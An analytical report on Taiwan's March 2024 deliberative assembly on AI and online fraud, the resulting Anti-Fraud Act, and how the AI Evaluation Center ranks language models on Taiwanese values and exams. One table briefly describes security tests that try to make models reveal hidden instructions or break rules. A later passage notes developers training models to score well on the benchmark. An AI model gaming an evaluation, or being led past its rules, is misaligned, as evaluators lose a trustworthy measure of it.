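The ministry gives the number of participants as 447 in some places and 436 in others. Liu explains that 447 people attended, and that 436 of them stayed for the whole event and completed both surveys. The percentages are therefore based on 436 people, and the loss of 11 can hardly have affected them. (The ministry's breakdown by gender has 233 men and 213 women, which makes 446. The first number is probably a misprint for 223.)

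Whether the 436 resembled the rest of Taiwan matters more. The organisers matched people by gender, age and region, and also weighted their answers, counting those from under-represented groups slightly more so that the sample matched the population on all three characteristics. This weighting did not correct for education. Of the participants, 34.7 per cent had a graduate degree, just over half had a college degree, and only 11.7 per cent had less schooling.

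The organisers had also planned for 53.6 per cent of the sample to need a computer or the internet at work, the share a government report had found among Taiwan's employees. The actual share was 92.7 per cent, leaving only 32 people who needed neither. The groups had very few market traders, cooks or cleaners to say what would help them, though a market trader may see as many fake advertisements as an office worker.

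Digital workers made up 104 of the 436. The ministry had planned to recruit about 50 digital workers outside the random draw, and its report is unclear about whether the 104 figure includes them. If it does, part of the sample was not random. The ministry has not published separate survey results for digital workers, which would have shown how much their views affected the totals.

Tang defended the online format by arguing that nearly everyone in Taiwan uses the internet and that the subject was online harm. Tang added that some older people were glad not to have to travel. This defence is reasonable with regard to age, since 29.4 per cent of participants were 60 or over. But Tang went too far in calling the sampling at least as rigorous as that of the most rigorous polls, because the response rate was tiny and the participants were highly educated.

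The ministry does not mention a control group of similar people who took both surveys without joining the discussion. Without one, the organisers cannot separate the effect of deliberating from that of answering the same questions twice, or of news that broke between the surveys. This is a serious problem for the smaller changes, but much less of one for algorithm disclosure, since it is hard to think of anything else that would have lowered support for the proposal by 27.5 points.

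Stanford has not published an analysis that could settle these points. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* confirms the attendance and the topics and refers readers to the ministry for other details.

The exact percentages are therefore not reliable estimates of national opinion. But nearly all the proposals, though not algorithm disclosure, would still have a majority even if national support were 20 points lower than in the assembly.

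### What the companies undertook

On 17 April, Tang presented the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tang had chosen three demands from the proposals with "overwhelming support". They were that companies label AI output and cite its sources, that platforms temporarily suspend accounts that persistently post deceptive content, and that makers of AI tools add watermarks or signatures to the tools' output. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly* is a full transcript, though attendees had 14 days to edit it.

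The companies mostly responded to these demands by describing what they were already doing. That March, Google had started requiring YouTube creators to disclose realistic AI-generated content. It planned to introduce penalties later, but its representative could not say when. It also put invisible watermarks in images made by its own models. OpenAI attached a record of origin to images from its DALL·E model. Teddy Lee of its Collective Alignment team admitted this was "not foolproof", because people could take a screenshot or delete the record.

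Meta was building systems to detect AI content. Its representative, Max Chen, said such content is not necessarily harmful, and Meta would remove harmful posts whether or not AI had made them. For accounts that repeatedly posted misinformation, Meta would first show their posts to fewer people and eventually remove them. Microsoft sent a statement afterwards supporting labels in "important scenarios". None of the companies announced a new measure in response to the assembly.

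Tang then asked them to let the AIEC test their models before people in Taiwan used them.

| Company | Answer on testing by the AIEC |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | It already gave outside researchers access to its models. Lee imagined it could do something similar for the AIEC, but wanted to talk to the team in charge |
| Meta | Anyone could download its Llama models and test them. Chen would take the AIEC's standards to colleagues to consider before Meta launched its chatbot in Taiwan |
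| Google | It preferred to provide documentation, and raised privacy, security and trade secrets. After Tang explained that the AIEC wanted only to send prompts to the model, its representative agreed to ask internally |
| Microsoft | It licensed its language models from another company and was probably not in a position to comment |

The Ministry of Digital Affairs later announced that all four companies had expressed a positive attitude to testing. That was misleading, because Google had objected to the request as it first understood it and Microsoft had taken no position. The ministry also reported a "preliminary agreement" from Meta and OpenAI, which was a generous description because the two companies had only offered to consult colleagues. In the conversation with the British consultants a few weeks later, Tang said that Microsoft had refused.

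Chen also asked the ministry not to hold global models to Taiwanese standards of language, and Tang agreed that those standards should apply to locally adapted versions. Tang told the companies to expect follow-up on regulation because the coming Anti-Fraud Act would include some of the measures.

### The assemblies that did not follow

Tang told the companies in April 2024 that the ministry aimed to run such assemblies at least twice a year. The ministry also promised more in its report, citing the success of this one. Tang wanted future assemblies to look at harms such as over-reliance on AI, addiction and emotional manipulation. At two a year, the ministry would have held at least four more by the middle of 2026, but its published records show no sign of any.

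Huang Yen-nun succeeded Tang that May. In an interview after 100 days in the job, published in the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *打詐打假、平台治理、新聞議價、AI生態圈怎麼做*, Huang emphasised building a digital industry worth NT$1 trillion, fighting fraud and making sure that people could trust AI systems. Huang also wanted a trustworthy way of evaluating AI, so that part of Tang's programme continued.

Lin Yi-jing was minister by October 2025. The ministry's reports to the legislature for October 2025 and April 2026 have nine chapters each, and none of the chapter titles mentions citizens' deliberation. In November 2025, the ministry's page on alignment assemblies still gave the 2023 Ideathon as its example and described the AI Basic Act as a draft. This evidence is inconclusive, because a single event might not get a chapter title and the page leaves out even the March 2024 assembly. But if the ministry had been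 asking random samples of the public about AI twice a year, it would probably have mentioned it somewhere.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs has continued to consult people about AI, mostly experts and interested parties. Its *Public‑Private Collaboration to Foster Trustworthy AI Governance and Development* describes an advisory council meeting on data governance and the AI industry, with experts from business, universities and research institutes. Its *第24次主管會議紀錄* (2026), the minutes of a senior staff meeting that May, records instructions for staff to follow public opinion on AI governance and communicate fully with stakeholders. The ministry had reported that the assembly's first demand was a continuing role in making policy, which is a good deal more than having staff follow public opinion.

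Volunteers can still take part by building tools. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *數位發展部「115年全國公民科技試驗場域推廣案」* (2026) invited civic-technology teams to work with local governments and offered four of them vouchers or gifts worth NT$300,000 each. The scheme resembles g0v's hackathons more than the 2024 assembly. It may produce useful software, but it does not consult a cross-section of the public on which rules AI should follow.

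## Did the March 2024 assembly produce the law on scam advertisements?

Taiwan's legislature passed the Anti-Fraud Act in July 2024, about four months after the assembly. Tang presents the Act as the participants' work. But the digital ministry had planned the Act's central measure, identity checks on advertisers, before the participants met, and the ministry's published results include no vote on the package that Tang describes. The assembly may have helped the bill pass. Scam advertisements have since become much rarer in Taiwan, probably in good part because of the Act.

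### Tang's account

Tang has described the assembly many times since leaving the ministry. Fake advertisements in which a celebrity seemed to recommend an investment were spreading online, and Tang says the ministry called the assembly in response. Participants had to convince the nine other people at their table before an idea could go forward. The three leading ideas were that advertisers should have to sign their advertisements digitally, that platforms should be liable for scams, and that the government should slow down platforms that did not comply.

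A language model then combined the groups' ideas into a package. In one account Tang identifies the model as TAIDE and counts 44 rooms, but in another Tang does not name it and counts 45 ideas from 45 rooms. The ministry recorded 44 groups. More than 85 per cent of the participants backed the package, the rest said they could live with it, and legislators of several parties supported it.

Tang's accounts of the timetable also vary. Tang has said that the law regulated advertisements "only two months after" the assembly, but elsewhere dates the draft to May and the Act to July. Two months is roughly the time from the assembly to the draft rather than to the Act.

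If this account is right, citizens recruited by text message wrote the core of a law that binds Meta and Google, a result no other exercise in Taiwan has matched.

### The vote that is missing from the results

The Ministry of Digital Affairs gives survey results for 17 proposals. None of them concerns the identity of advertisers, compensation for fraud victims or slowing down a platform.

The survey almost certainly did not contain a package made from the groups' ideas. Participants rated the same proposals before and after the discussion, so the organisers had to write them in advance. The ministry could have held a separate vote at the end of the afternoon, but its report does not mention one.

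The participants leaned towards giving every internet user a unique anonymous digital ID. This differs from the proposal Tang calls the assembly's "main recommendation", under which a signature would show the public who paid for an advertisement. An anonymous ID would show only that a real person was behind an account.

The call for ways to verify information, which the Ministry of Digital Affairs announced soon after the event, comes a little closer to the law. According to the ministry's transcript of the 17 April meeting with the AI companies, Tang gave digital signatures as one example of how to do this. But the signatures in the three demands Tang then put to the companies were marks on AI-generated content. They would show which tool had made a picture, not who had paid to promote it. The demands did not include compensation or slowing.

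The 85 per cent figure may come from individual survey questions. Heavy fines and primary responsibility for platforms each had just over 85 per cent support, and Tang may later have remembered such answers as a single vote on a package. The published figures do not support the claim that everybody else could live with it, because they do not separate neutral participants from opposed ones.

The part about TAIDE conflicts with what Tang said at the time. When the British policy consultants asked in May 2024 whether anyone had been sceptical of analysis by AI, Tang replied that the ministry had not used Talk to the City when drafting the Act, and had relied on "old-fashioned reading" of the material from Stanford's platform. TAIDE's first public version also came out in April, so any use of it on 23 March would have involved an unreleased model. Officials more likely did the combining themselves,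 by reading the material.

One early record supports Tang. In *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*, held by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs shortly after the assembly, Tang said that participants favoured both digital signatures and more oversight of platforms where people pay for influence. Tang was therefore connecting the assembly with signatures soon after it took place. Some groups may well have discussed all three ideas, but that would not mean the package had 85 per cent support. The transcripts of the discussions would show who proposed what and how the rest of the table responded.

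Others who described the assembly did not treat the law as one of its results. The Participedia entry's section on influence and outcomes covers only what participants thought and learned, although Liu revised the entry in December 2024, five months after the Act passed.

### What came before the assembly

The order of events matters more than the missing vote, because the assembly could not have produced measures that the government had already adopted or planned.

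- **2019:** Facebook agrees to check the identity of political advertisers in Taiwan and to refuse foreign money for political advertisements.
- **2023:** an amendment to Taiwan's securities legislation makes platforms liable for investment scams. As Tang explains the rule, a platform that has received notice of a scam advertisement and fails to remove it must cover the victim's loss.
- **The week before the assembly:** Tang announces that identity checks will extend to all advertisements during 2024.
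- **23 March 2024:** the assembly meets.
- **Mid-April 2024:** the digital ministry becomes the regulator of large online advertising platforms.
- **May 2024:** the cabinet approves the draft Act. Lo Cheng-chung, a law professor writing in the Taipei Times that July, says it sent the draft to the legislature along with bills on surveillance and money laundering.
- **July 2024:** Meta meets the ministry on 4 July and promises to give priority to removing high-risk accounts and advertisements. The legislature passes the Act later that month.
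- **30 September 2024:** the ministry opens a website where the public can report online fraud.
- **30 December 2025:** the legislature amends the Act.

*Conversation with Global Taiwan Institute*, a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, records Tang telling American visitors a few days before the assembly that the ministry was already working with Facebook and Google on a new default. A digital signature would prove that an advertiser was a real person, and anyone without one would count as a bot.

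Tang also praised the liability rule for investment scams. Tang said the government had not yet fined Facebook, but that the company "complied magically" once it risked having to repay victims. Tang wanted the same arrangement "for each and every harm".

So at least two of the three ideas that Tang later credited to participants (signatures and liability) were on the minister's agenda before the participants met. The third, slowing platforms down, does not appear in that conversation. If participants contributed something new, it may have been this idea, but it is also missing from the survey results, the April meeting and the ministry's description of the cabinet's draft.

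Tang told the visitors that the assembly would find out which measures people across the parties considered proportionate. The ministry would then pass on the result with the message that the public already wanted an anti-fraud law, "so please pass it as ASAP". This is a reasonable use of public deliberation, because a minister who wants new powers over private companies should find out whether people think those powers go too far. But on this account participants were judging measures that were already planned, whereas Tang later described the participants as inventing them.

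The ministry's report on the assembly is also more careful than Tang's story. It says that the results "correspond" to the cabinet's recent draft. (One of its headings, "Advocating for Legislation based on Public Feedback", implies more, but the text below it says only that the feedback "aligns" with the draft.)

### What the Act requires

Tang gave the Stanford students a practical reason for requiring signatures. Google already checked advertisers' identities on YouTube, yet fake advertisements kept appearing under the name of Xie Jinhe, a well-known financial commentator. The advertisements replaced one character of his name with its simplified form or with one that sounded the same. Tang suspected that someone in another jurisdiction was using forged credentials. A scammer who steals a photocopy of an identity card can open any number of accounts with it. A digital signature from a state-approved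 authority works for one document at one time, so nobody can reuse it to open another account.

The ministry aimed the rules at paid promotion. Under the definition Tang described, a post becomes an advertisement when a company or individual pays to boost it. PTT, a popular Taiwanese discussion board, and Wikipedia fall outside the rules because they do not let people pay to reach a wider audience. Tang considered this more proportionate than regulating speech in general, and worried that signatures could harm whistleblowers and other anonymous speakers.

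One of the students pointed out that if a marketing firm secretly pays an influencer, the influencer's signature identifies the influencer but not the firm. Tang answered that Taiwan's law against foreign infiltration would at least have "a real trail to work with". Such a trail is less useful than knowing who paid for the message.

Platforms must now authenticate users, appoint a compliance officer, draw up a fraud prevention plan and publish a report every year, according to DKI APCSS (2026), a research and training centre of the US Department of Defense. The table compares the main duties on advertisements with what existed earlier and with the closest result from the assembly.

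| Duty under the Act | Before the assembly | Closest survey result |
|---|---|---|
| Verify who is advertising | Facebook checked political advertisers, and the ministry planned to extend checks to everyone | None on advertisers |
| Carry no fraudulent advertisements, and remove reported ones within 24 hours | Platforms had to compensate victims of investment scams they had been told about | 86.9% for suspending users who seriously break the standards |
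| Disclose AI-generated or deepfake images of people in advertisements | Google and Meta had disclosure rules of their own | 89.7% for labels on AI-generated content |
| Pay fines for breaches | The investment-scam rule provided for compensation but not fines | 85.5% for heavy fines on platforms that misuse AI |

The Act's provisions on disclosure and fines match the assembly's results best. Participants wanted labels on all AI-generated content, but the Act's disclosure rule covers only images of people in advertisements. The fines they had in mind were for platforms that damage information integrity by misusing AI, not for platforms that are slow to delete fake investment advertisements, though most participants would probably have fined those too.

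In May 2025 officials in Taipei found 1,623 fraudulent advertisements on Meta's platforms and told the company to remove them. Meta missed the deadline for 77 of them, about 5 per cent, and the ministry used its powers to fine it NT$2.5 million. The fine came to about NT$32,000 (roughly US$1,000) per late advertisement, which is very little for a company of Meta's size.

The size of possible fines seems to have mattered more. Communicate Online's *Meta Devised ‘Playbook’ to Delay Action Against Scam Ads, Reuters Report Reveals* summarises a Reuters investigation of Meta's internal documents. It reports that Meta complied in Taiwan after regulators warned that fines could exceed the company's local profits. This threat addressed the participants' worry that fines would be smaller than the profits from breaking the rules, whether or not the regulators had heard that worry from them.

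The amendments of December 2025 mostly dealt with offenders. Chen and Lin (2025) report in *Legislative Yuan passes law amendments to increase fraud penalties* that anyone who defrauds victims of NT$1 million or more now faces three to ten years in prison. The earlier threshold for high-value fraud was NT$5 million. Prosecutors can have suspicious accounts flagged and transactions on them suspended. Courts may reduce or waive sentences for offenders who turn themselves in and fully compensate their victims within six months.

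According to DKI APCSS, these amendments came directly from recommendations by the government's Anti-Fraud Coordination Center and from regular talks between officials and legislators. The government evidently did not need another assembly to revise the Act.

### How far the advertisements fell

*United Against Fraud* (2026), by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, reports that the ministry's scans of advertising platforms now find very few of the scam advertisements that were common in 2024.

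| Type of advertisement | Worst week of 2024 | Average week in June 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment and finance | 77,484 | about 388 | 99% |
| Impersonation | 38,139 | about 670 | 98% |

Comparing the worst week of one year with an average week of another exaggerates the fall, but not by much. Even if a typical week in 2024 had only a quarter as many scam advertisements as the worst week, investment scam advertisements would still have fallen by 98 per cent and impersonation scam advertisements by 93 per cent.

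Tang's figure of 94 per cent is therefore believable, but Tang describes it as the fall in "deepfake investment scams" in one account and in "impersonation scam ads" in another. An advertisement becomes a scam only when somebody falls for it, and the ministry's figures do not show how many of the advertisements used deepfakes. Tang's remark that "you just don't see deepfake ads anymore" also goes further than the ministry's findings, since its scans were still detecting nearly a hundred impersonation advertisements a day in June 2026.

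The scans cover two kinds of advertisement on advertising platforms. A fake shop may not count as either, and romance scams can start with a private message instead of an advertisement. Scammers also change their wording once they learn what a scanner looks for. The ministry has not published how many known scams its scanner misses.

Reports from the public are a partial check on the scans. By 13 July 2026 people had sent 1,105,170 reports to the ministry's website, and officials had confirmed 542,082 of them as fraud. Confirmed reports have averaged about 25,000 a month since the site opened, whereas the June 2026 scans found the equivalent of about 4,600 a month. The comparison is rough, because the reports include messages as well as advertisements and the average includes 2024, when fraudulent advertisements were much more common. If officials were still confirming close to 25,000 cases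 a month in June 2026, the scans would be missing most of the fraud that people encounter. Monthly figures for confirmed reports would show whether they were.

The Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2025), reports that Meta cleaned up its search results in Japan while officials there were considering mandatory verification. Japan did not impose it, and Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other markets. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the tactic as hiding fake advertisements. A regulator that relied on such searches could think that scams had disappeared when they had only become harder to find. This is unlikely to explain the fall in Taiwan, because Carrier Management does not list it among those markets and Meta did introduce verification there. The possibility is still a good reason for the ministry to publish how its scans work.

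Some independent evidence also suggests that the rules work. In December 2025 the Taipei Times carried an article by a reporter who had tried to place an experimental scam advertisement through Meta's system. The reporter could choose the United States, Britain, the European Union, India and Brazil, but not Taiwan or Singapore.

### Did people lose less money?

Fewer scam advertisements would matter little if scammers took as much money in other ways. DKI APCSS reports that losses from online scams fell by half, or nearly US$700 million a month, in the first 12 months of the government's wider anti-fraud programme. It also puts Taiwan's losses for 2024 at more than US$7.4 billion, or about US$620 million a month. Half of that monthly average is only about US$310 million, so the two figures must come from different counts or different periods, or one of them is wrong. Losses probably fell,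 but the amount is uncertain.

The Act's rules on advertisements can explain only part of the improvement. During the same period, banks used AI to detect suspicious accounts, whose number fell from a peak of 150,000 to fewer than 1,000. A new warning centre at the justice ministry blocked US$24 million in illicit transactions in a year, and the government ran campaigns to help people recognise scams. If a victim believes a fake advertisement but the bank stops the transfer, losses fall even if the advertisements haven't changed.

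Scam advertisements were also under pressure from efforts other than the Act. The Taiwanese Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Voluntary Departmental Review of SDGs in Ministry of Digital Affairs* (2025) lists the Act, the reporting website and real-name rules for platforms together as the ministry's tools against fraud. Meta was also working on the problem outside Taiwan, and told Horwitz and Tham of Reuters that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent worldwide over 18 months. Some of the fall in Taiwan might therefore have happened without the Act, though at 98 or 99 per cent it was much larger than the worldwide fall.

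Reuters reported that in Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by as much as 29 per cent in the countries concerned. That is a large effect for one rule, but much smaller than the fall the ministry reports. The rest of the fall could have come from faster removal, fines, the ministry's scans or verification becoming more effective over time. Meta and the ministry may also have counted different things.

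### Where the advertisements went

Some of the advertisements that disappeared from Taiwan were shown to people in other countries instead. Communicate Online reports that, according to Meta's internal assessments, the company's systems often rerouted scam advertisements to other markets when one country blocked them. Techzine reports that former employees said the same. Meta thereby recovered much of the revenue it would have lost.

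Taiwan's legislature is responsible for protecting people in Taiwan, so this does not make the Act a failure, but it does change what other governments can learn from the figures. A country that copies the Act can expect fewer scam advertisements at home, while the worldwide total may fall by much less. If every country required verification, the advertisements could not shift to countries without it. Meta had estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about US$2 billion and reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 per cent, and it chose to verify them all only where the law required it.

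Taiwan's own legislators do not seem to share Tang's view that the problem is "all but solved". When they amended the Act in December 2025, they also passed a resolution urging the digital ministry to strengthen its oversight of advertising platforms, improve disclosure and set up local customer service.

### What the assembly may have added

Even if the Act has worked well, the assembly may have had little to do with producing it. The best argument that the assembly mattered is that the bill passed within about two months, despite what Lo described as "turmoil in the legislature" after May 2024. Tang told the British consultants that legislators were happy with the 85 per cent figure. A legislator who worried about giving the state power over Facebook could point to a cross-section of voters who approved.

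But legislators had other reasons to act quickly. Tang acknowledged in the same conversation that they already understood the harm because they were public figures and scammers impersonated them too. Lo describes one fake advertisement that showed President Lai and his predecessor promoting fur seal pills. Few politicians would want to defend a vote against stopping such advertisements. Singapore also requires platforms to verify advertisers, apparently without holding a comparable assembly.

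An ordinary poll might have given the ministry an equally useful figure, because participants already supported heavy fines before the discussion, slightly more than they did afterwards. Deliberation did not create that support, but some legislators may have been reassured that it survived the arguments against fines.

The ministry does not list algorithm disclosure among the Act's duties. That proposal lost more support during the discussion than any other. If officials left it out because of the assembly, then the assembly affected the law, but no published record shows that this was their reason.

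By the grades set out earlier, the government answered the participants, and the law changed in a direction most of them supported. Two pieces of evidence that the assembly caused the change are missing: a cabinet draft from before 23 March 2024 that lacks one of the Act's main duties, and a record of the drafters adding that duty because of what participants said. Speeches in which legislators cited the assembly as a reason for their votes would support Tang's more modest claim that it helped the bill pass.

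## How does the AI Evaluation Center test models for Taiwanese norms?

The March 2024 assembly's main request about language models was for the AI Evaluation Center (AIEC) to test them for information integrity. The centre does not appear to have added such a test. It publishes a ranking based on university entrance papers and a set of questions on "Taiwan values". Taiwanese and American models do well on the values questions, and Chinese models mostly do badly. Taiwan News reports that the centre had assessed 163 models by late August 2026.

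### Who runs it

Officials wanted a local benchmark because foreign models are trained on so little Taiwanese text. In its report on Taiwan's language models, the Control Yuan cites an NSTC estimate that less than 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's training data is in Traditional Chinese. Shortly before the centre opened, Tang said it would also look at how models "confabulate" (present inventions as fact) and work with Taiwan's many national languages.

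The AIEC is part of the digital ministry's agency for digital industries. The government-backed Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) and the National Institute of Cyber Security, which Tang chaired while minister, do most of the technical work. Both helped prepare the agency's draft evaluation guideline of March 2024, which gives the centre a policy committee and a technical review panel.

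The work has three parts:

- **Rules.** The centre decides what to test and how.
- **Laboratory work.** An approved laboratory tests the product and writes a report. ITRI's measurement centre was the first to win approval, according to Meishi Journal's *台灣AIEC評測中心42款模型實測指南*, a trade article.
- **Certification.** The cyber security institute reviews the report and issues the certificate.

This arrangement stops a laboratory from certifying its own work. But the safeguard is weaker than it looks, because the examiner and the certifier wrote the rules together, and ITRI also built the testing tool and its question bank.

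Nobody has to take the test. The guideline is voluntary and applies to five industries that the ministry oversees, including telecommunications and internet services. It recommends testing language models in high-risk uses, such as hiring or school admissions, and lets companies decide about the rest. It puts chatbots in the "limited risk" group, so the recommendation does not reach an ordinary chatbot. (The AI Basic Act has its own provisions on risk.)

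Testing was also still free in September 2026, although the ministry had originally planned to introduce charges gradually, according to Euroview's *MODA inaugurates AI evaluation centre*. Companies at the ministry's results event that month estimated that a comparable evaluation abroad would cost them NT$1 million to NT$2 million each time, according to the United Daily News website's *台灣主權 AI 評測出爐 近40家業者參與、4家國產模型表現亮眼*.

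### The ten aspects

The guideline defines ten things that an evaluator should examine:

1. **Safety:** a failure does not harm people, property or the environment.
2. **Explainability:** people can find out why the system gave a result.
3. **Resilience:** the system adapts to new conditions and needs.
4. **Fairness:** it treats groups and individuals equally.
5. **Accuracy:** its output is close to the true result.
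6. **Transparency:** users know its purpose, design and training data.
7. **Accountability:** somebody answers for what it does.
8. **Reliability:** it keeps working well when the input is noisy or unexpected.
9. **Privacy:** it does not expose personal facts.
10. **Security:** it withstands attacks and misuse.

The laboratory's automated test for language models covers five of these. According to SayIt, ministry officials told the British policy consultants in May 2024 that some of the others need "societal inputs" or expert review. The guideline calls for companies to involve the people affected when they manage risks, but gives the public no role in choosing the centre's own questions.

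### A laboratory test, step by step

1. The tester chooses the aspects to examine, the risk level and the field in which people will use the model.
2. The company connects its model to the testing tool and hands over its settings, such as how much randomness it allows in answers. The laboratory can then test the same configuration that the company sells.
3. The tool selects questions from the bank and sends them to the model. A full test has about 300.
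4. Software compares the meaning of each answer with what the question requires, and several language models check the judgement.
5. The laboratory sends its report to the cyber security institute.

ITRI's staff used to mark the answers by hand, which took almost two weeks. According to 聯合新聞網's article on ITRI's method, the automated version takes 90 minutes, and the approach comes from the statistics behind standardised tests such as TOEIC, an English exam.

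The draft guideline describes the original questions for each aspect:

| Aspect | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Checks whether the model uses Taiwanese vocabulary |
| Reliability | Gives the model a short text built around certain words and asks for its keywords; also tries misspelt and reordered words |
| Security | Tries to make the model reveal its hidden instructions or break its rules |
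| Privacy | Checks answers for identity card, telephone and credit card numbers |
| Fairness | Changes one characteristic of a person in a question and checks that the answer stays the same |

The accuracy test in this version is narrower than its name suggests. The guideline's sample prompt asks a model to translate an English sentence into Traditional Chinese. In an invented example, a model would pass if it translated "video" as 影片, the usual word in Taiwan, but fail if it used 視頻, the usual word in China. A model could therefore do well on the test even if it makes false statements, as long as its Taiwanese Mandarin is good. The trade article reports that the test now also covers factual errors and Taiwanese law.

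The fairness test comes closest to testing a social norm. It lists 16 characteristics, including religion, nationality, political views, pregnancy and care for relatives. In another invented example, a landlord asks whether to let a flat to a nurse from Vietnam. The advice should stay the same if the tester changes Vietnam to Japan. ITRI asked experts from several fields to help with these questions, which cover Taiwan's own ethnic groups and religions.

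ITRI expects that using several models as judges will reduce differences between human markers. That is reasonable for spotting a telephone number. But if the judges are foreign models, they may agree with each other because they share the blind spots that the centre is looking for. ITRI could deal with this by naming the judges and having people in Taiwan re-mark a sample of the fairness answers.

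The draft guideline sets no pass mark, but the certifiers must be using some standard by now, because mashdigi's *APMIC ACE-1-24B passed the AIEC trustworthy test certification* reports that a model from the Taiwanese company APMIC has passed. 聯合新聞網's *工研院AI評測技術獲AI Award特優 降低AI導入風險* reports that ITRI had tested more than 110 products by May 2026, over 90 per cent of them from private companies.

### The public ranking

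The ranking is separate from certification and uses three other measures. The ministry explained in the Liberty Times' *AI懂台灣嗎？* in March 2026 that the centre takes questions from the last five years of Taiwan's university entrance exam. The Chinese papers test reading and language, and the social studies papers test knowledge of Taiwan's history, politics and society. The third measure is whether a model has a Taiwanese viewpoint.

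The AIEC has published results since October 2025. The trade article describes a round of 42 models and dates it to 2024, but the round included GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, so the date must be wrong. The figures below are from the results of 1 May 2026, by which time the centre had tested 131 models. The Liberty Times' *最懂台灣的AI是「它」？* took these figures from the centre's website.

| Model | Taiwan values | Entrance exam |
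|---|---|---|
| ACE-1-24B (APMIC, Taiwan) | 100% | Chinese 83.8%, social studies 71.6% |
| Grok-3 (xAI, United States) | 92% | Relatively low in social studies |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro (United States) | 80–90% | Mostly 80–90% |
| Gemma-3-TAIDE-12b (Taiwan) | 84% | Chinese 54.5%, social studies 58.8% |
| Smaller Qwen and GLM models (China) | Mostly 40–60% | Some above 70% |

The larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, scored as high as 80 to 90 per cent on some exam papers but did worse on values, on average, than American or Taiwanese models. So the values questions measure something that the exams don't. TAIDE scored well on values but poorly on the exams, where small models from Google and OpenAI beat it.

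Small differences in the values scores probably mean little. The exact scores that newspapers have reported (84, 92, 94, 96, 98 and 100 per cent) are all even numbers, as they would be on a 50-question test. If the test has 50 questions, TAIDE was four answers behind Grok-3. If those questions were drawn from a larger bank, a score near 90 per cent would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

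The published results for Taiwanese companies are also selective. Nearly 40 companies had taken part by September 2026. Lin Yi-jing, the digital minister, told them not to worry about bad marks, because the ministry would help them improve and would publish good results only if they agreed. This is a sensible way to get nervous companies to take part, but the public may never hear about the Taiwanese models that did badly.

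### How to write a question about values

The exam questions have official answers. For the values questions, the ministry looks for subjects on which people in Taiwan largely agree and China's official account differs. The trade article describes the measure more broadly, as covering democracy, human rights and everyday language, but the ministry's description is the better guide.

These three invented questions show how the accepted answer can rest on different things:

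- **Law:** Can two women marry in Taiwan? (A) Yes. (B) No. The accepted answer is A, because the law says so.
- **History:** Has the People's Republic of China ever governed Taiwan? (A) Yes. (B) No. The accepted answer is B, and the historical record settles it.
- **Values:** Who should decide Taiwan's future? (A) The people of Taiwan. (B) Everyone in China and Taiwan together. The accepted answer would presumably be A, but only opinion can settle it.

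The marriage question would not qualify as a values question under the ministry's criteria. Legislators have settled the law, but many people in Taiwan still disagree with it.

Somebody therefore has to decide which opinions are common enough to count. The ministry's explanations in March and September 2026 did not say who decides or how they check. The standard may also have loosened slightly, from "high" consensus in March to "a certain" consensus in September, though this could be only a difference in wording.

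The scoring method can also affect a model's results. In his 2025 lecture on testing generative AI, Lee Hung-yi of National Taiwan University uses a sample question that asks for Taiwan's highest mountain, with Xueshan, Yushan and Alishan as options A to C. A computer can mark it by checking whether the reply matches the correct letter, B. If the question instead asks how high Yushan is and the key is "3952 metres", requiring an exact match fails a model that replies "Yushan is 3952 metres high". Multiple choice avoids this, but a model that writes "Yushan" instead of "B" may lose the mark for ignoring the format even though its answer is correct.

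### Knowledge, position or behaviour?

The entrance exam papers mostly test knowledge and reading. Their great advantage is that nobody at the ministry wrote them to make a point about AI. But past papers and their answers are easy to find online, so a developer may have unintentionally trained a model on them.

The values questions test something closer to a political position. Lin was fairly open about this in September, when he argued that a model usually reflects the views, values and ideology of the country that trained it. How much a question tests political position depends on its wording. Answering "Who should decide Taiwan's future?" means taking a side, while "Who do most people in Taiwan think should decide its future?" is a factual question about public opinion. A model that knows what people in Taiwan think but declines to take sides would pass the second question and could fail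 the first, though many users would consider it the better model.

Grok-3, an American model with no special training in Taiwanese life, outscored the model that Taiwan's government built for the purpose. The simplest explanation is that the questions separate Beijing's account from everyone else's, and a model made in California is unlikely to repeat Beijing's. If so, the test would miss American influence, since its questions were chosen because China disputes the answers. Chien Lee-feng, an industry adviser to the cabinet whom the Control Yuan quotes, warned that people who ask ChatGPT questions in Chinese get answers shaped by English-language content and could become highly Americanised without noticing.

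Developers can also train models specifically to score well. Taiwan AI Cloud, a computing company, adapted three foreign models that then scored 94 to 98 per cent on values, according to 聯合新聞網's *台智雲主權AI模型「懂台灣」 AIEC榜單350億參數以下居第2、第3*. The company says some of its models improved by more than 70 per cent over the original versions. A rise from 55 to 94 per cent would be an improvement of that size. The models may have learned more about Taiwan, or they may just give more correct answers while remaining otherwise unchanged.

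APMIC retrained ACE-1 on text that the ministry provides. The new model, ACE-3, scored 100 on values, 100 on Chinese and 94.6 on social studies. 聯合新聞網's *最懂台灣價值 APMIC模型ACE-3躍升數位部AIEC評測全球第一* reports that these scores put ACE-3 first in the world on the AIEC's list. ACE-1 already had full marks on values, so the test could not have shown any improvement there.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs lists the AIEC among the applicants to use its public training text, along with TAIDE and Google. If the centre takes questions from the same text that developers train on, models may score well partly because they have memorised it. According to the trade article, the formal certification tests use a private question bank, which would reduce this risk, but it is unclear whether the ranking does too.

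None of the three measures shows how a model behaves in use. A pupil who asks for help with an essay on Taiwan's history gets several paragraphs, and the choice of facts and names in them matters more than whether the model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly. The company offering the chatbot may also have changed its behaviour by adding instructions or connecting it to a search engine. When the centre opened, the ministry promised to probe models with changing and challenging tests instead of a fixed set of questions. The laboratory's security test does some of this, but the ranking, which is what newspapers report and companies advertise, does not.

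The centre could test how much this matters by having each model write short essays on the same topics as the values questions and asking people in Taiwan to mark them without knowing which model wrote which. If the models that scored high on the multiple-choice test also wrote the better essays, the test would be a reasonable shortcut.

### One answer key for a divided society

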